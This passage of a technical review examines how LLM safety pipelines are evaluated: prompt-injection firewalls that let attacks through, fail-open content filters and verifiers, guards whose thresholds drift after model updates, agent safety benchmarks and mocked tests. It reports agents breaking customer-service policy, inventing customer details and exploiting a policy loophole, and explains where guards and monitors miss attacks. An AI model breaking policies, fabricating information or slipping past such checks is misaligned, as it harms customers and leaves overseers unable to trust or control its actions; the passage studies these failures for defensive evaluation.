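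Commercial filters can also fail open. Microsoft documents that if the content filter in its Azure AI service is down or takes too long, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error message inside the response, so a test that checks only the success code would count the unfiltered answer as a normal one.

### Recording which layer acted

Quincozes and colleagues recommend that a hybrid firewall record which layer inspected each item. To show what such a record adds, the breakdown below covers the 504 attack runs on new cases, calculated from their published totals.

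| Outcome | Hybrid | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules stopped the attack | 228 | 0 |
| LLM stopped the attack | 0 | 249 |
| LLM answered but missed the attack | 0 | 222 |
| LLM gave no valid answer and the attack passed | 0 | 33 |
| Attack passed without reaching an LLM | 276 | 0 |

The two firewalls have similar attack success rates (54.8% and 50.6%) for different reasons. Improving the LLM would help the second firewall but not the first, which needs a better router.

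The refund shop could keep the same record with four entries per request: whether a rule decided it, whether the pipeline called the LLM, whether the LLM gave a valid answer, and the final outcome. The number of LLM calls is the sample size for any claim about the LLM. If it is zero, as in the hybrid's second test, there is no LLM score to report. The record doesn't show whether the LLM's decisions were right, so someone still has to label a sample of them.

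A record kept during development would also have cast doubt on the perfect score before anyone wrote a new case. If it had shown that the LLM stopped none of the 228 attack runs, the team would have known that they had tested only the fixed patterns, and only on attacks those patterns were written to match.

### A good guard in a poor system

A high component score can also hide a poor end-to-end result. Dantas and colleagues cite an example from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested customer-service agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents completed few tasks safely. A task counted as a safe success only if the agent reached the right final result without breaking a policy, for example by changing an order before checking the customer's identity.

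They compared three designs. In the simplest, one LLM acted directly. In the second, the same LLM planned a step, proposed an action and then, as the verifier, approved or rejected it. The third design also gave the verifier the written policy rules. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, ran every task three times in each design, for 2,970 conversations in all. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in safe success.

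| Design | GPT-OSS, airline | GPT-OSS, retail | GLM, airline | GLM, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Verifier | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Verifier with policy rules | 0.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

The 94% figure (94.1%) is for GPT-OSS on retail tasks. With the policy rules, the agent succeeded safely on 0.6% of these tasks and reached the right result unsafely on another 20.9%. Without any verifier, the unsafe successes were 21.2%. Blocking nearly all the unsafe proposals therefore had almost no effect on how often the agent reached its goal by breaking the rules.

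One reason is that the 94.1% is calculated per proposal. An agent that makes a forbidden proposal three times can add three interceptions, but a single unsafe action that gets through makes the whole conversation unsafe. Conversations were unsafe mainly because agents made up customer details they should have obtained, and a verifier that reads only text can't easily tell where a detail came from. Sah and colleagues suggest a symbolic check that would reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result.

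Despite the name "verifier tax", the table doesn't show that the verifier lowered safe success. Safe success was close to zero without a verifier, and in GLM's airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to about 5% with one. Rejections also did little to stop agents from finishing. Among conversations without tool errors, agents reached the right result, safely or not, in 18.7% of those where the verifier rejected something and 21.3% of those where it didn't. The clearest drawback was extra computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

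The verifier did sometimes work as intended. In one conversation, a customer demanded a full refund for a flight they said they had booked 10 hours earlier, but the airline's record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old. The verifier blocked the agent just before it issued the refund. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person, which was the correct result.

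This design also had a fail-open step. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one anyway. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 conversations with a verifier, and one of those 28 ended in success. Failing open mattered much less here than in the firewall test, where it accounted for 33 of 255 successful attacks.

Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate and say other researchers need to replicate it. The study also used small models that rarely completed a task safely under any design, so the verifier had few safe completions to preserve. A stronger agent might recover from rejections far more often.

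A second experiment, in *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), found a similar gap with a more capable agent that operates a desktop computer. Such an agent, told to clear a user's YouTube history, might also delete unrelated browsing history. LLM guards first labeled 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guard, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 79.9% right. It then supervised an agent on 45 complete tasks.

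| Result out of 45 tasks | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped before completion | 0 | 2 |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it stopped a run that had previously been safe. The 79.9% was a poor predictor of this result because it included many easy actions. The guard correctly judged every action from ordinary tasks, but only 50.0% of those from the kind of task in the full test.

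Giving a guard more influence doesn't reliably help either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guards that predict an action's consequences. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. It also cost much more to run and sometimes reduced the number of completed tasks.

Other guards do improve complete runs. Human reviewers for *AgentGuard* (2026) compared a coding agent's behavior with and without a guard. They counted 129 cases where the guard made the agent safer and 32 where it had an adverse effect, mostly the loss of harmless work. The guard introduced new unsafe behavior in only seven cases. A test of single actions could not have produced these counts, because the reviewers had to see what the agent did after the guard intervened.

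### The case for judging only the whole

These results support a serious argument for ignoring component scores altogether. Customers of the refund shop care whether the right people get their money, not how well an LLM translated a sentence. The OSGuard result suggests that a developer could spend months improving a component score without making the system any safer.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues, as engineers who study accidents long have, that a component can be reliable but safety belongs to the whole system and its surroundings. Accidents happen even when every part works perfectly, and a system can be safe with unreliable parts, as when aviation safely uses imperfect AI weather forecasts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and calls claims that a component is safe "merely technical artifice" when they lack a context of use.

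Checking an agent's steps can also penalize good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers, in most cases, to grade what an agent produced, since agents often find valid steps that the test's designers did not expect. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5, which failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. In a safety pipeline, however, the steps can be part of the outcome. The airline might not want its agent to use that loophole, and an agent that pays the right refund without checking who is asking has still put the shop at risk.

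The argument is right that a developer shouldn't release a pipeline based on component scores alone, but it is a much weaker reason to measure only end-to-end performance, because an end-to-end score describes one set of cases and one version of the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* itself holds that a safety claim should cover every foreseen state of the system and its environment, which is far more than one test can cover.

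### What can change after the test

The cases a pipeline receives can change, as they did for the hybrid firewall. Its 0% attack success rate accurately measured the whole system on the development set but did not predict the 54.76% rate on new attacks. A developer who knows the rule coverage and the LLM's catch rate separately can use the earlier case-mix formula to estimate how a different mix would change the end-to-end result.

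Changing the LLM can also disrupt parts of the pipeline that nobody has touched. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a guard called a probe, a simple classifier that scores each prompt using an LLM's internal activity and flags it if the score reaches a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the LLM with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

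In 10 of 18 comparisons, the guard's rate of flagging harmless prompts at least doubled. In one, the rate fell by at least half, which made the guard more permissive than intended. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. At those rates, the refund shop's guard would wrongly flag about 1,500 of 10,000 harmless requests instead of about 100.

This did not show up in AUROC, a common component score that gives the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. It depends only on how prompts are ranked, so if an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though many more harmless prompts can cross the threshold. A useful component test has to measure the decisions the component makes.

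Rerunning a whole-system test that included harmless requests would detect the jump in false alarms, but the developer has to know that something has changed to know when to rerun it. Anthropic recommends running automated tests after every change to the agent and every model upgrade, and watching live use for problems that the tests miss. This is good advice, but a provider can alter a model without changing its name, as probably happened with GPT-5.4 on the insurance questions, and new attack patterns appear without notice.

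A lower score on the second run also doesn't show which part to fix. In Shire and Kim's experiment, it was the threshold. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, without anyone having to label new prompts.

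## Surveys of how results are reported

Quincozes and colleagues disclosed that their hybrid firewall never called its LLM on the new cases. Without that detail, readers would have credited the hybrid's score to the rules and the LLM together. We found no published count of how many papers on hybrid tools report component scores or live LLM runs, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from surveys of agent safety research, safety benchmarks and software tests.

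### A review of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues surveyed research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents, following PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. Their review is also the source of the translation error rates and the "verifier tax" example discussed earlier. In late May 2026, they ran eight search strings on six databases and found 71 distinct records. One reviewer rejected 24 after reading the titles and abstracts and nine more after reading the full texts, leaving 38 studies.

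They rated each study's risk of bias on four points: whether the tested safety properties matched real risks, whether the controls and baselines were adequate, whether the results might apply beyond toy tasks, and whether the study disclosed failures. Six studies had a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk. The high-risk group included studies with a limited evaluation in one domain and studies that relied on an LLM judge without correct answers to check it against. The remaining six were surveys, position papers or descriptions of basic agent designs, and had no test results to rate.

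Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine principal claims using GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of four possible problems: flawed studies, conflicting results, tasks unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at Moderate and seven at Very Low, the bottom level, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. This was generous, because observational studies start at Low under GRADE's own guidelines. Every claim lost at least one level, so all nine would have ended at Very Low from that starting point.

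Flaws that could lower a study's rating by one level included not reporting variation between runs, testing a single model family and releasing no code, so the ratings don't show how many studies ran their LLM only once. Of six systems that enforce rules while an agent runs, the review found a figure for the delay added by the checks for only one, and none of the 38 studies measured the effect on the time a complete task takes.

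The review has significant limits of its own. The team kept no individual records of the papers it rejected, so nobody can recheck those decisions. In September, three authors screened the titles and abstracts of 37 papers from a repeated search and agreed unanimously on 32. All three accepted 11 papers that the review had missed, ten of which were available before the original search. They also all rejected three papers that the review includes. Those three are among the four studies it lists for one of its two Moderate claims, that LLMs write syntactically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

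At least two of the missing papers describe hybrid tools, according to the summaries in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). In GuardAgent, an LLM writes the code that checks an agent's actions, and ShieldAgent uses LLMs to retrieve and run rule-based checks. The review may therefore underrepresent hybrid tools, which matter most for this report.

### Benchmarks without written rules

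Hong and colleagues reviewed safety and security benchmarks for tool-using agents. They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026, used a small LLM to filter out those that proposed no benchmark, and read the remaining 301 themselves. They kept 80 and classified the safety instructions that each benchmark gives the agent.

| Safety instructions given to the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
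| None | 49 |
| A general goal, such as maintaining "discretion and security" | 19 |
| Concrete rules | 5 |
| Rules for a single task | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The first two groups contain 68 of the 80 benchmarks, or 85%. All five benchmarks with concrete rules test agents that do a narrow job, and four are about customer service. For example, one rule is that an airline's agent can't help with a booking if the customer has already flown any part of it.

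Without a concrete policy, rule coverage depends on who builds the pipeline. If the refund shop's policy were only "be careful with refunds", a rule engine would have nothing to enforce, and the LLM would have to judge every request. One developer might add a $500 limit and another a $200 limit, and they would get different rule coverage on the same test cases. Developers can't always derive a rule from a benchmark's expected answers either. Hong and colleagues found one benchmark in which the expected response to a question about a sales lead was to refuse it as a privacy violation, while the expected response to a nearly identical question was to answer it.

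### How much of a policy code can enforce

Where concrete policies existed, Hong and colleagues split them into individual requirements and judged whether ordinary code could guarantee each one. This analysis included only two of the benchmark policies, so they added a third, which LLMs wrote for an assistant that handles medical records.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
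| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records (LLM-written) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The often-quoted 74% therefore comes from three policies, and without the LLM-written one it would be 86%. Most of the enforceable requirements need only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Code can't guarantee requirements such as using the right tone, not making up information, and deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

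The 74% is a share of requirements, not of test cases, so it doesn't measure rule coverage. The two figures would match if a test had one unsafe case for each requirement and the code caught every case it could. A pipeline with a useless LLM judge would then score 74% overall, 82% on the airline policy and 60% on the medical one. A test that concentrated on refund limits and ticket ownership could have rule coverage close to 100% and hardly involve the judge. In real conversations, coverage could be well below 74%, because a ban on made-up information applies to almost every message the agent sends.

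Hong and colleagues then tested live agents, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5, with and without the code checks. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the simulated user was trying to cause a violation. With the checks, the rate was zero in every test. The checks did not reduce the share of tasks completed, which rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant. GPT-5's rise from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks could easily be due to chance.

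The zero follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers counted only violations that the checks recognize and block. The in-car benchmark's broader measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on an LLM judge, rose from 83% to 97%, so the judge still found violations in some tasks. The researchers wrote the checks themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an LLM could have translated the policies into checks correctly.

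### Mocks in tests that coding agents write

Coding agents now write many software tests, and if they tend to use mocks, more pipelines may end up with tests that never call the real LLM. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025, drawn from 2,168 projects that contained configuration files for coding agents.

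| Measure | Coding agents | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| All commits that add mocks to tests | 8% | 3% |

The last row can be calculated from the published counts. It matters because the paper's abstract describes the 36% and 26% as shares of all commits, but they are shares of test commits only.

Part of the ten-point gap reflects differences between projects. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors inside the same project, they found a negligible difference in projects where agents were less active and a small one where agents were more active. In the projects with more active agents, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. The "other" group may include agents' work that developers committed under their own names, which would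 make the difference look smaller than it is.

Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names in test code. These names show that a test replaced something, but not whether that was an LLM or a database. Promptfoo, a tool for testing LLM applications, had the most agent-written commits that added mocks. They made up 148 of the agents' 232 test commits in that project (64%).

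A mock is also less useful if it behaves differently from the part it replaces. *Executable but Unfaithful*, the October 2026 study of faulty stubs discussed earlier, used 165 tasks based on Java and Python projects. The researchers removed the mocks, stubs and related checks from working tests, then asked six LLMs and three coding agents to fill them in. They measured whether the completed tests ran successfully and how closely the new stubs matched the originals, using an F1 score that rewards reproducing the original stubs and penalizes adding ones that don't match.

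On the Python tasks, about 96% of test cases passed for both GPT-5.5 and the coding agent mini-SWE-agent. But GPT-5.5's stubs had an F1 score of 72%, compared with 49% for mini-SWE-agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model. A developer who looked only at the pass rates would have missed this difference. Giving coding agents more time helped them produce tests that ran, but did not make the mocks more faithful. Some stubs that differ from the original may still be reasonable, so these scores don't translate directly into error rates.

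Neither study measured safety tools specifically. Their results are a reason to check what a coding agent has mocked in a pipeline's tests, but they include no estimate of how often such tests leave out the LLM.

### What papers disclose about their runs

Two smaller audits looked directly at reporting. In one of them, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), Moghadasi scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, the software used to run it, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or fully specified a copy of the test environment that others could reuse. These scores measure disclosure, so a paper with a low score may still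 have correct results.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews methods for training LLMs by working out which steps in a long answer or task deserve credit for the result. Only one of 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated training runs, compared with nine of 27 papers on agents and related settings. Repeating a test usually takes much less compute than repeating training, so papers on safety pipelines may report repeated runs more often.

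### Advice on runs, intervals and components

Bjarnason and colleagues cite proposals going back to 2019 that language model researchers report multiple runs and confidence intervals. More recent guidance also covers agents and the systems around them. The table compares three examples, including Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a long technical review.

| Source | Number of runs | Uncertainty | Separate parts |
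|---|---|---|---|
| Jarmak | Three per task to start, then enough to detect the smallest difference that matters | Every run's score, the mean, the standard deviation and an interval for the difference between versions | Score the retrieval of information separately from the answer |
| Pan and colleagues | Repeat each task and report how often every attempt succeeds | Use a statistical model that suits the type of data | Record each step, and don't multiply reliabilities without evidence of independence |
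| Dantas and colleagues | Several, with the model version and settings fixed | Confidence intervals | Report rule-language coverage, safe task completion and delay separately |

Jarmak gives an example of why one run is not enough. In a comparison of two configurations on five coding tasks, one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the whole lead came from a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead on that task had disappeared and the overall lead was 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

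Three runs are a sensible start but often too few for a final comparison. Three runs of each version would reliably detect only gains of about 3.4 points or more, by the method Bjarnason and colleagues applied to their 500-task test. Jarmak therefore recommends choosing in advance how large a difference would change the decision, using a pilot to estimate the variation, and calculating the number of runs needed. If the test can't detect a difference of that size, the tester should report that limit and not conclude that the versions are equal.

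A confidence interval can also be too narrow. Jarmak cites an experiment in which bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave false positives about 10% of the time with fewer than ten runs, instead of the nominal 5%. Pan and colleagues show another cause using records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on California roads. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied more than expected under the simple model. After the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. The refund shop could make the same mistake if its judge's errors came in bursts and the shop treated them as independent.

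The advice on separate parts is less consistent. Jarmak's reason for scoring retrieval separately is that a tester can then tell which stage caused a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to an LLM that translates rules for a checker. Pan and colleagues want logs that link each result to the tools used, the permissions checked and any human intervention, which would help a tester find the cause of a failure. The three measures that Dantas and colleagues propose would keep a single combined number from hiding a fast pipeline's poor coverage, but none of them is a score for the LLM component. They define coverage as the share of safety properties that the rule language can express, so it would stay the same even if the LLM translated all of them incorrectly.
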